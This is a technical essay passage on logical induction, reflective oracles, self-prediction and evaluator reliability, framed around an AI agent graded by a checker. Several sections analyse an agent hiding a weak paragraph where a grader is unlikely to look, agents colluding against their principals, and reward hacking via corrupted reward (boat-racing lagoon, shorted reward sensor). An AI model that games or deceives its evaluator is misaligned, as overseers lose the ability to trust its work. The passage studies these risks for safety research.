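A checker usually reads a proof about as fast as the agent can write it, so the agent has little to predict. But suppose the agent has a list of short programs, each of which would print a proof too long to store. The claim "The checker accepts what program $n$ prints" takes a moment to write down but might take centuries to test. If the checker would accept all these proofs, $T$ proves each such claim, since each is the result of a finite computation. The agent's probability for the $n$th claim on day $n$ therefore tends to 1, even if the computation would finish long after day $n$. Suppose instead that the price of a share in the day's claim kept falling below 95 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait for the computation to finish, collect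 \$1 and buy again. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than \$1 at stake.

The checker will often accept some proofs and reject others. If 70% pass, and no efficient method can pick out a group of proofs with a different pass rate, the probability the agent assigns to a proof passing approaches 70%. If the checker can accept, reject or time out, the sum of the agent's probabilities for the three outcomes approaches 1, even when the agent can't tell which will happen.

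Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose verdicts come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every proof in a block gets the same unpredictable verdict. The agent is right to give every proof in a distant block a 50% chance. But if all the proofs in a block of a billion pass, its record looks badly calibrated. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the agent's average error returns close to zero infinitely often. The average error tends to zero if an efficient program can work out each verdict before the agent has to forecast the next.

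### Is the checker's theory consistent?

Let $\text{Con}(m)$ be the claim that the checker accepts no proof of $0=1$ with $m$ symbols or fewer. Choose any computable function $f$, however fast it grows. As we saw earlier, a consistent $T$ proves $\text{Con}(f(n))$ for each $n$. The claim is also quick to write down, since the agent can name $f(n)$ without computing it. By provability induction,

$$P_n\big(\text{Con}(f(n))\big) \to 1.$$

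So the agent becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up within bounds far beyond anything it could search.

An agent that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would also pass this test. Logical inductors do better because they learn to distrust inconsistent theories. If a program efficiently lists inconsistent theories, the probability the agent assigns on day $n$ to the $n$th theory being inconsistent tends to 1 as $n$ grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find. The agent can also learn to trust consistent theories stronger than $T$, again within finite bounds. For example, if standard set theory is consistent, an agent that starts from Peano arithmetic can come to trust it in this way.

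The unbounded claim, that the checker accepts no proof of $0=1$ of any length, is different. If $T$ is sound, it neither proves nor refutes this claim, so the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price fell towards 0. A trader with \$1 could buy one share when the price reached 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for \$1 in total. Since $T$ never refutes the claim, some labelling always makes every share worth \$1, so the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price cannot rise towards 1.

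The agent never becomes certain that the theory $T$ is consistent, however many texts it checks without finding a proof of $0=1$. The axioms of $T$ also hold in structures with "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. One of these could code a supposed proof of $0=1$ that no checker could ever read, and no list of theorems rules this out. An agent that satisfied Gaifman's condition would be certain of consistency, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can satisfy that condition and also be coherent in the limit. The lack of certainty seems a small loss, because every proof the agent will ever submit has a finite length that somebody could bound in advance.

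A logical inductor does not learn whether its theory $T$ is sound. The market pays \$1 on every theorem of $T$, so the price of each theorem tends to 1 whether or not it is true. For example, adding the negation of the Gödel sentence $G$ as an axiom gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. A logical inductor over that theory becomes certain of this negation, which is false, and no trader can profit by betting against it. The agent learns from experience which proofs the checker accepts and how strongly to expect the checker to remain consistent, but it assumes that the accepted theorems are true.

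### Why this does not contradict Löb's theorem

$T$ proves every claim of the form "if the checker accepts text $n$ as a proof of $A_n$, then $A_n$", because $T$ proves either $A_n$ or that the checker doesn't accept the text. So for any efficiently listed sequence of texts, the agent's probability for the $n$th claim tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The agent comes to trust the checker about particular texts, including texts it hasn't had time to check.

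Löb's theorem is about the more general claim $\Box A \to A$, which $T$ proves only if it proves $A$. In a logical inductor, the limiting price of a sentence is 1 if $T$ proves it and below 1 otherwise. It follows that

$$P_\infty(\Box A \to A) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad T \vdash A.$$

The agent therefore never becomes certain that the checker is right about an unprovable $A$. Its limiting probability could still be 99.9%, because Löb's theorem restricts what $T$ proves, and a high probability is not a proof. The agent's probabilities converge to a limit, but it never derives the soundness of its checker.

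The agent also can't prove, inside $T$, that its prices will behave this well. Suppose $T$ proved provability induction without any extra assumption. The result would then apply to the sequence in which every sentence is $0=1$. $T$ refutes that sentence, so the prices tend to 0. But if $T$ were inconsistent, it would also prove $0=1$, and the prices would tend to 1. They can't do both, so $T$ would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The results in *Logical Induction* assume that $T$ is consistent, so the agent must assume it too in order to use them.

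### Claims about the agent's own prices

A program computes the prices, so $T$ can express claims about them. The introspection theorem says how accurate the agent's beliefs about its own prices become. Take efficiently listed sentences $\varphi_n$, bounds $a_n$ and $b_n$ that a program can efficiently compute from the prices, and positive margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to 0. Then there are errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day $n$:

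- if $a_n + \delta_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n - \delta_n$, the agent gives "$a_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n$" a probability above $1 - \varepsilon_n$;
- if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is at or below $a_n - \delta_n$, or at or above $b_n + \delta_n$, the agent gives that claim a probability below $\varepsilon_n$.

The reflection principle of 2013 gave the agent similar self-knowledge with complete certainty, but no program could compute the agent's probabilities. A logical inductor is computable, but it may be wrong about its own probabilities when they are very close to a bound, and its other errors vanish only in the limit.

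The last section mentioned sentences that amount to "today's price of this sentence is below $p$", whose prices tend to $p$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any rational $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 and call it paradox resistance. It holds because a trader could exploit prices that kept straying from $p$. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence for day $n$, and take $p = 0.8$. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, $\chi_n$ would be true on all of them. A trader could buy at under 79 cents, wait for the agent's deductions to prove the sentence, collect \$1 and repeat. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, $\chi_n$ would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for more than 81 cents. Both traders can obey the continuity rule by tapering their trades to nothing as the price nears 80 cents. Since neither can exploit the market,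 the price must eventually stay between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any narrower band around 80 cents.

The fraction of days on which $\chi_n$ is true also keeps returning close to 80%, so no efficient statistical test finds the price biased. After day $n$, the agent can compute what its price was, and the price of $\chi_n$ then moves to 0 or 1.

### Trusting later probabilities

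Should the agent trust the probabilities it will have after more thought? Let $f(n)$ be a day after $n$ that a program can compute in time polynomial in $f(n)$, and let $E_n$ be the expected value that the agent computes from its prices on day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues first show that, for efficiently listed sentences $\varphi_n$, the difference between $P_n(\varphi_n)$ and $E_n(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n))$ tends to 0, so in the long run the agent doesn't expect its probabilities to move in a predictable direction.

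This is weaker than trust. In their shorter account of 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent that gives a claim 50%, and is sure that it will later find out the truth and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability is still 50%. To rule this out we might require

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \ge p.$$

But no sensible agent should satisfy this for every sentence. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below $p$". An agent that learns its later probability for $\varphi$ will exceed $p$ should conclude that $\varphi$ is false.

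The self-trust theorem avoids the problem by blurring the condition. Let $I_n$ be 0 if the later price is at or below $p_n$ and 1 if it is at least $p_n + \delta_n$, rising in a straight line in between. Let $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$E_n\big(\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\, I_n\big) \gtrsim p_n\, E_n(I_n),$$

where $\gtrsim$ means that any amount by which the left side falls short tends to 0. Dividing both sides by $E_n(I_n)$ gives roughly the condition we wanted. The division is informative only if $E_n(I_n)$ doesn't itself shrink to 0. If the agent grows ever surer that its later price won't exceed $p_n$, the theorem tells us nothing about what it would believe on learning that the price will exceed $p_n$ after all.

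Unlike trust along the chain of theories $T_5, T_4, T_3$ and so on, this kind of self-trust doesn't weaken from one day to the next, because the agent uses the same algorithm and the same $T$ every day. But the theorem is about the agent's own later prices, and approving a successor with a different design is a harder problem. A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions, so it can't approve anything without a further decision procedure.

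The agent can learn to trust another source of claims. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe later ones that he could not prove. Provability induction supports the comparison if the source is a polynomial-time program that produces only theorems. This guarantee doesn't cover a successor that thinks for much longer than its parent, because the successor may not be such a program.

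*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, introduces logical induction just after describing programs that cooperate only if they find a short proof that their opponent will cooperate. Those programs treat a claim whose proof is slightly too long the same as a claim with no hope of proof, whereas an agent that assigned prices to claims could tell the two apart. The overview describes the design space for agents that can read each other's code as almost entirely unexplored, and warns that such agents might collude against the people they work for.

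### Misleading an agent with true theorems

The trainer chooses which proofs an agent sees and in what order, and may be able to steer the agent's beliefs this way even if every proof is valid. Suppose an agent that updates by Bayes' rule gives 50% to $A$, "the checker's theory is consistent", and 10% to $B$, an unrelated theorem whose proof it hasn't seen. The trainer could announce $B$, which would leave $A$ at 50%. Instead the trainer announces "if $A$, then $B$", which is also a theorem. Because the agent thinks $B$ is unlikely, its probability for $A$ falls to $0.05/0.55$, or about 9%. The trainer then picks another unrelated theorem, $C$, to which the agent gives 1%, and announces "if not $A$, then $C$". The agent's probability for $A$ rises to about 91%.

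Demski (2018), in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, explains that a trainer can do this to any agent with a computable Bayesian prior, arbitrarily many times and by arbitrarily large amounts, without saying anything false. He calls such agents "trollable". His earlier *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that they remain trollable if they update on "$\varphi$ has a proof" instead of on $\varphi$ itself.

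Demski's post describes Sam Eisenstat's way around the problem. Every sentence $\varphi$ has a positive weight $\mu(\varphi)$, and the weights add up to 1. The agent assumes that its teacher draws sentences at random by weight, discarding any that contradict earlier ones by simple propositional logic. When the third announcement is $\varphi$, the agent updates on "the third announcement is $\varphi$", which takes into account that the teacher could have announced something else.

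As long as the announcements haven't settled $\varphi$, the agent assigns a probability of at least $\mu(\varphi)$ to $\varphi$ being announced next. Its probability for $\varphi$ therefore can't fall below $\mu(\varphi)$, and likewise can't rise above $1 - \mu(\neg\varphi)$. If $A$ and its negation each have weight 0.001, the probability of $A$ stays between 0.1% and 99.9% until $A$ is settled, whichever theorems are announced. Within that range, a teacher can still make the agent's probabilities badly wrong for a while. But the probabilities converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences the teacher eventually announces, not on their order.

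Eisenstat's agent is wrongly certain that its teacher will eventually settle every sentence. A teacher who announces only theorems of a sound $T$ will never announce $A$ or its negation. Demski shows that the agent's probabilities converge anyway. His results concern the limit of the agent's beliefs and include nothing like provability induction, which makes a logical inductor recognise patterns before the proofs arrive. A logical inductor's probabilities also converge, because a trader could profit if they kept swinging forever. A commenter on *an untrollable mathematician illustrated*, a cartoon version of the post, calls logical induction "untrollable but not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution".

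### How long the agent has to wait

All the theorems about logical inductors describe the long run. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because one bad day can't give a trader unlimited gains. The logical induction criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the probability the agent assigns to the particular proof it has to submit today.

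Provability induction implies that, for any list of theorems and any error bound we choose, the agent's error eventually stays below that bound, but it doesn't limit how long this takes. For single sentences, we can show that no general method can calculate the wait. Suppose a program could give us, for each sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within one quarter of its limit. We could run the market until that day and read off the price. We would then have a program that approximates a coherent probability function to within one quarter on every sentence, and we saw earlier that no such program exists.

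The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is also extremely slow. To set each day's prices, it goes through possible price lists one by one until it finds one close enough to the fixed point. It tests each list against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, and just 50 sentences have more than $10^{15}$ labellings. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

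By day $n$ the agent is also simulating $n$ different traders, so it needs far more computing power than any one of them. This extra power lets it catch every pattern that they could have exploited. An agent might have such an advantage over a checker whose rules fill a few pages, but it has no obvious advantage over a grader that is itself a large neural network.

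## Can a world-model contain an evaluator as complex as the agent?

Suppose the grader is as capable as the agent, and each tries to predict the other. The proof-writing agent has one weak paragraph, which it can put in either half of its explanation, and the grader has time to read only one half closely. The explanation passes if the grader chooses the half without the weak paragraph. To decide where to put the paragraph, the agent could run a copy of the grader. But the grader chooses which half to read by running a copy of the agent, which runs a copy of the grader, and so on, so neither program ever finishes.

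An agent can have a complete description of a grader that has a complete description of the agent, because a standard programming trick called quining gives two finite programs access to each other's source code. The problem arises when both try to run these descriptions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore's observation that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also taking part in the game. Giving both sides more computational power doesn't solve this. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop, would let the agent predict an ordinary grader, but not in general a grader with its own halting oracle.

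### Exact copies and summaries

The agent can predict the grader's verdicts without containing a copy of the grader. A grader with a trillion parameters might fail every explanation over 500 words and pass the rest, and an agent could learn that rule from past verdicts. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that there is no limit to how much simpler a predictor can be than the sequence it predicts. He measured the complexity of a sequence of 0s and 1s by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and counted a predictor as learning the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever, a program that prints it has to be about a million digits long, but a predictor that always says 0 learns it.

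Other sequences do need a complex predictor. As in Oakes and Dawid's result, a program can run a copy of any predictor and print the opposite of each prediction, and this program is only a small fixed amount longer than the predictor. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$, since otherwise one of those sequences would contradict all of its predictions. Legg also constructs such a predictor with complexity only slightly above $n$.

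Running time limits the agent more than size does. One short predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th digit some program prints within $2^n$ steps, at least from some point on. That would include the verdicts of any practical grader working through a computable list of explanations. After $n$ digits, the predictor runs every program of length up to $n$ for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, and copies the first one that fits the data, which takes an enormous amount of time. The argument from opposites also applies to time, because a grader that runs the predictor and reverses its prediction needs only slightly more time than the predictor. An agent therefore can't learn to predict every grader that has slightly more time than it has.

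A consistent formal system also can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity once that complexity is high enough, even if the system can express the claim. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices.

### Why AIXI can't model itself

AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, faces the same problem even with unlimited time. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, weighted towards those with shorter programs. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, because some of the programs it has to weigh run forever without producing their next output, and no program can identify them all. So none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of AIXI, and if its grader is also an AIXI, none of them is correct. A hypothesis containing a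 computable approximation of that grader might still predict it well, but the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions converge to the truth holds only if the truth is among its hypotheses.

Benya_Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, argued that the problem affects any perfect Bayesian agent. Such an agent must work out everything that happens in each world it considers, including its own decisions if it is part of that world. We could let AIXI consider environments that contain a halting oracle, but it would then need a stronger oracle to weigh them, and its hypotheses would still not include itself. The result is a hierarchy like those of theories and languages, in which each agent can model only weaker agents.

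### An oracle for programs that use the same oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the ladder by weakening what the oracle has to reveal. A query consists of a program $M$, which may flip coins and may itself query the oracle $O$, and a rational number $p$. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy

$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad \Pr(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0,$$

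where $M^O$ is the output of $M$ when it runs with $O$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. An oracle that satisfies these conditions for every query is called reflective.

Consider a program that queries the oracle about itself with $p = \tfrac12$ and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If it were more likely to output 1 than 0, the oracle would have to return 1, and the program would always output 0. If it were less likely to output 1, the oracle would have to return 0, and the program would always output 1. So it outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. The rigged grader has no such solution because it has direct access to the agent's number. A program with a reflective oracle receives only the answers to its queries. By varying $p$, it can find another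 program's probability to any number of decimal places, but it can't confirm the exact value.

To show that some oracle meets the conditions for every query at once, we can use Kakutani's theorem, as in the proof for the reflection principle. A candidate consists of two infinite lists. One gives the chance that the oracle returns 1 on each query, and the other gives the chance that each program outputs 1. We correct a candidate as follows:

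- For the query $(M, p)$, the new chance is 1 if the candidate gives $M$ a probability above $p$, and 0 if it gives $M$ a probability below $p$. If the two are equal, any chance from 0 to 1 will do.
- For a program, we look one step ahead. If the program stops, its output settles the new chance. If it takes an ordinary step, we copy the chance listed for the program in its next state. If it flips a coin or queries the oracle, we average over the two possible next states, using the candidate's odds.

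Each candidate has a set of corrected versions because the choice at equality is free. These sets meet the theorem's conditions for much the same reasons as in the earlier proof, so some candidate is one of its own corrections. That candidate's first list describes a reflective oracle. The proof also covers programs that may never stop, because the oracle can treat the probability of never stopping as if it belonged to either output.

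An agent with this oracle can choose between two actions with a single query. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the expected values of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(u_1 - u_0 + 1)/2$, and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. Suppose the grader reads the first half of the explanation with probability $g$. The explanation passes with probability $g$ if the weak paragraph is in the second half, and $1-g$ if it is in the first, so the agent's query asks whether $g > \tfrac12$. The agent's program has to run the grader, but the program halts because the grader also makes just one query. If $g$ were above one half, the agent would always put the weak paragraph in the second half, the grader would always read that half, and $g$ would be 0. If $g$ were below one half, the same reasoning would make it 1. So $g$ is one half,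 and the agent also chooses at random with equal odds.

In general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own. For every Nash equilibrium of a finite game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it, so if a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents expect. As with the reversed grader, an agent's belief about its evaluator can be correct because of an arbitrary choice rather than evidence.

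### Hypotheses that include agents like oneself

So far the agent has known the grader's program. A learner has to start with a prior over possible graders that includes the true one. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players in a repeated game all give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, they learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Such a prior is said to contain a "grain of truth", and it is hard to construct because a Bayesian player's best strategy is usually more complicated than the strategies it considered for its opponents.

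Suppose two players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best strategy against any mixture of these has the same form, so each player's hypotheses include the other player's strategy. If we add the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best strategy may not be one the players consider.

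*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle to construct a list that includes every computable strategy and still has this property. The agent in the paper considers every environment that some program with access to the oracle can generate, and it predicts using a weighted average over all of them. Without the oracle, no program could compute that average, for the same reason that no program can compute AIXI. The oracle assigns the missing probability of programs that never stop, so a program with access to it can generate the average. Choosing the best action takes only one more query. The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and its hypotheses include an environment that contains another such agent.

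The prior weight of the true hypothesis limits how badly the agent can predict. If the truth $\nu$ has weight $w$, the agent's probability $\xi$ for any series of verdicts $x$ satisfies

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\nu(x).$$

Suppose a forecaster loses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability $q$. If the agent gave the true hypothesis a prior weight of $w$, its total loss can exceed that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. If $w$ is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, the same as the loss from guessing 50% on 20 verdicts. But if we weight hypotheses by simplicity, a grader whose shortest description takes a billion bits has a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The bound is then about a billion bits, which an agent that always guessed 50% would take a billion verdicts to lose. An agent with such a prior may learn much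 faster than this if a simple summary fits the verdicts, but having the exact grader among its hypotheses helps it very little.

Good predictions don't guarantee good actions either. Leike and colleagues describe two players of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. (The agent and grader above are playing a version of this game.) The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by adapting. But each starts out nearly certain that any change of habit would lead to zero reward forever, and does well enough not to risk it. Neither ever tests this belief, even though both players' priors contain a grain of truth. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks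 again. Agents that do this end up close to a Nash equilibrium even if they don't initially know what game they are playing.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach one in the limit. The program builds a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It checks whether the table breaks the oracle's rules when each program runs for at most $k$ steps. It extends tables that pass and backtracks when no extension passes. For each $k$ there are finitely many possible tables, so the search eventually settles on a sequence that converges to a reflective oracle. Nobody can tell at a given stage how close the answers are, which is also true of the computable approximations to a coherent probability function.

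### Predicting oneself

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repaired and extended this result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two of them, Leike and Taylor, had worked on the 2016 paper, which they now say didn't correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper proves that Bayesian players with these beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game.

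It also explains why a well-known impossibility result doesn't apply. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered players whose rewards each include a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous range. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if both options are exactly equally good, and the random amounts give an exact tie zero probability. So the players don't randomise, and they can't both predict each other and act rationally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs so that the options tie exactly. The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the oracle, and nothing obvious in the training of a neural network would adjust the network's beliefs so precisely.

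The paper then applies the construction to an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts the environment's behaviour and its own later actions, then takes the action that looks best given both predictions, rather than planning ahead. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers, but they did not construct a set of policies for which this holds. Reflective oracles provide such a set, so an agent can consistently hold probabilistic beliefs about itself as well as about its grader. The argument that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally also depends on another technical condition, which remains unproved.

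Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by removing the boundary between agent and environment. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so its beliefs about itself and others can inform each other. If two agents are similar, what one does is evidence of what the other will do. The paper measures similarity by how well the agents' programs compress together. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so a simplicity prior gives them more probability. The framework uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses.

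The size problem is smaller when the developers have built the agent and the grader from the same base model. A hypothesis can then describe that model once and list the differences, so it doesn't need another billion bits for the grader. The agent can also use its own reaction to an explanation as evidence of how the grader will react.

The agent's own choices also become evidence, which can change what it does. When two copies of an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect because they consider only what their actions cause. An agent that reasons as Meulemans and colleagues propose cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice. The same reasoning would make it harder to hide the weak paragraph, since an agent inclined to put it in the second half would have to count that inclination as a reason to expect a similar grader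 to look there.

### Agents with limited time

These results show that equal capability doesn't by itself prevent an agent from assigning sensible probabilities to a grader's verdicts. The infinite regress has a consistent solution, and Bayesian learners can include that solution among their hypotheses. But the results concern behaviour claims, and an agent could predict all of the grader's verdicts without knowing which were correct.

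The solution also assumes that the agent and the grader use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent's model of itself. Two networks trained from the same base model may have similar habits of prediction, but this is a much weaker condition than receiving consistent answers to every query about each other.

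A real agent has no oracle, and both it and its grader have to stop computing at some point. The regress therefore ends, but where it ends depends on how much computation each can do. If the grader uses all its computation to predict the agent, an agent with the same amount can't run the grader and still have time to act on the result. It has to use a summary of the grader, and these theorems don't establish how accurate the best summary within its limits would be. Legg's argument covers only the worst case, a grader that computes the agent's prediction and does the opposite. Few developers would build such a grader on purpose. But if they keep retraining a grader on the explanations that the agent wrongly expected to pass, they bring it closer to this worst case, and the agent's summary will tend to fail on the explanations the agent was most confident about.

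## Can an agent learn from its feedback that the evaluator is wrong?

An agent may be able to predict its evaluator's verdicts but unable to tell which are right, and self-reference doesn't cause this problem. Suppose a checking program accepts or rejects short answers without looking at the agent's probabilities, so that no claim about the checker is self-dependent, and suppose the agent has unlimited time to think. The agent can still learn whether the checker is reliable only from evidence, and a good checker and a bad one may produce the same evidence.

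### What an acceptance is worth

Say the agent is considering two possibilities. A good checker accepts 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones. A lax checker accepts 95% of all answers, true or false. The agent gives the good checker a probability of 0.8 and the lax one 0.2, and it knows that 70% of its own answers are right. It submits an answer, and the checker accepts. A good checker would have done so with probability $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$, and a lax one with probability 0.95. By Bayes' rule,

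$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{accept}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.68}{0.8 \times 0.68 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.74.$$

The agent trusts the checker less after the checker accepts its work, because it knows that a good checker would catch most of its own mistakes. Ten acceptances in a row would lower its trust to about 0.12, whereas a single rejection at the start would have raised it to 0.96.

This reasoning depends on the agent knowing its own accuracy, which it can't have learned from the checker it is trying to assess. Suppose instead that it gives equal chances to being right 70% of the time and to being right always, whichever checker it has. If it is always right, a good checker accepts 95% of its answers, the same rate as the lax checker. Any series of verdicts is then as likely if the checker is good and the agent is always right as it is if the checker is lax, so no amount of feedback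 can change the odds between these two possibilities. If the checker accepts 95% of a long series of answers, the agent can rule out only the combination of a good checker and 70% accuracy. Its trust in the checker then settles at two thirds, and its confidence that it is always right rises from 50% and settles at 83%.

In general, if a fraction $a$ of the agent's answers are true, and the checker accepts a fraction $t$ of true answers and $f$ of false ones, the acceptance rate is

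$$at + (1-a)f.$$

The verdicts let the agent estimate how often the checker accepts its answers, but not the three unknowns that determine this rate: how often the agent is right, how often the checker accepts true answers, and how often it accepts false ones. An acceptance rate of 68% fits an agent that is right 70% of the time and a good checker, which accepts 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones. It also fits an agent that is right 30% of the time and a reversed checker, which accepts 5% of true answers and 95% of false ones.

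The agent could learn a lot about the checker by submitting one answer that it knows to be false. Its trust in the checker would rise from 0.8 to about 0.99 if the checker rejected the answer, and fall to about 0.17 if the checker accepted it. Submitting an answer that the agent knows to be true would not help in this case, because both checkers accept 95% of true answers.

The agent can test the checker without knowing which answer is false by submitting a claim and its negation, since exactly one of them must be false. If the checker's errors are independent, a lax checker accepts both about 90% of the time, and a good one does so less than 5% of the time. The agent's trust in the checker falls to 0.17 if it accepts both and rises to 0.97 if it accepts exactly one. But a reversed checker, which tends to accept false answers and reject true ones, would also accept exactly one about 90% of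 the time. The agent can therefore learn from this test that the checker distinguishes true answers from false ones, but to learn which kind it accepts, the agent needs at least one answer whose truth it has established in some other way.

Training may give the agent little chance to run such tests. Submitting a known falsehood to a good checker usually lowers the agent's reward, so an agent trained to win acceptances learns to avoid it. The falsehoods an agent can recognise may also be unrepresentative. A grader that rejects "2 + 2 = 5" might still accept the subtle errors that the agent misses, which are the cases where the agent most needs the grader to be right.

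### Can an evaluator vouch for itself?

Philosophers call a closely related problem bootstrapping. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without ever checking it. Whenever the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right that time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Each step looks acceptable, but the procedure is worthless because it would have given the same result with a broken gauge.

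Vogel was criticising reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. If we had to establish a source's reliability first, we would need other sources, whose reliability we would also have to establish. In 2010 Jonathan Weisberg argued that bootstrapping is a problem for other theories of knowledge too. He proposed, roughly, that a conclusion reached by way of intermediate conclusions should get no more support than our original data gave it directly.

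The agent in the worked example obeys a rule of this kind because it uses Bayes' rule. After ten acceptances, a bootstrapping agent would count ten true answers, all accepted, and conclude that the checker is excellent. The Bayesian agent counts only what it observed, which is that the checker accepted ten answers, and lowers its trust in the checker from 0.8 to 0.12. A trained network could easily make the bootstrapping agent's mistake. If we train it to believe whatever the checker accepts, and then ask it how often the checker is right, it will compare the checker's verdicts with beliefs that came from the checker. A model that grades its own answers could make a similar mistake.

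### Corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in a general form. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. They then add a corruption function $C_s$ for each state, and the agent observes only

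$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

$C_s$ may leave the reward unchanged in all but a few states. One of the paper's examples is an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Another example is an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

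"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much more true reward the agent could have collected had it known everything from the start. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that when every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer.

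The proof pairs any world with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead. We adjust the corruption functions so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. If its expected true total over $t$ steps is $G$ in the original, it is $t - G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any behaviour could achieve in the original. The agent's regret is $M - G$ in the original and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$ in the mirror world. The two regrets sum to $M - m$, so at least one is $\tfrac12(M-m)$ or more. Choosing the original world with the largest possible $M - m$ gives the theorem. The reversed checker example relied on the same symmetry, since swapping truth and falsehood throughout left the verdicts unchanged.

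Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore assume that developers guarantee some states, such as those in the laboratory, are free of corruption, and that at most $q$ of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high rewards.

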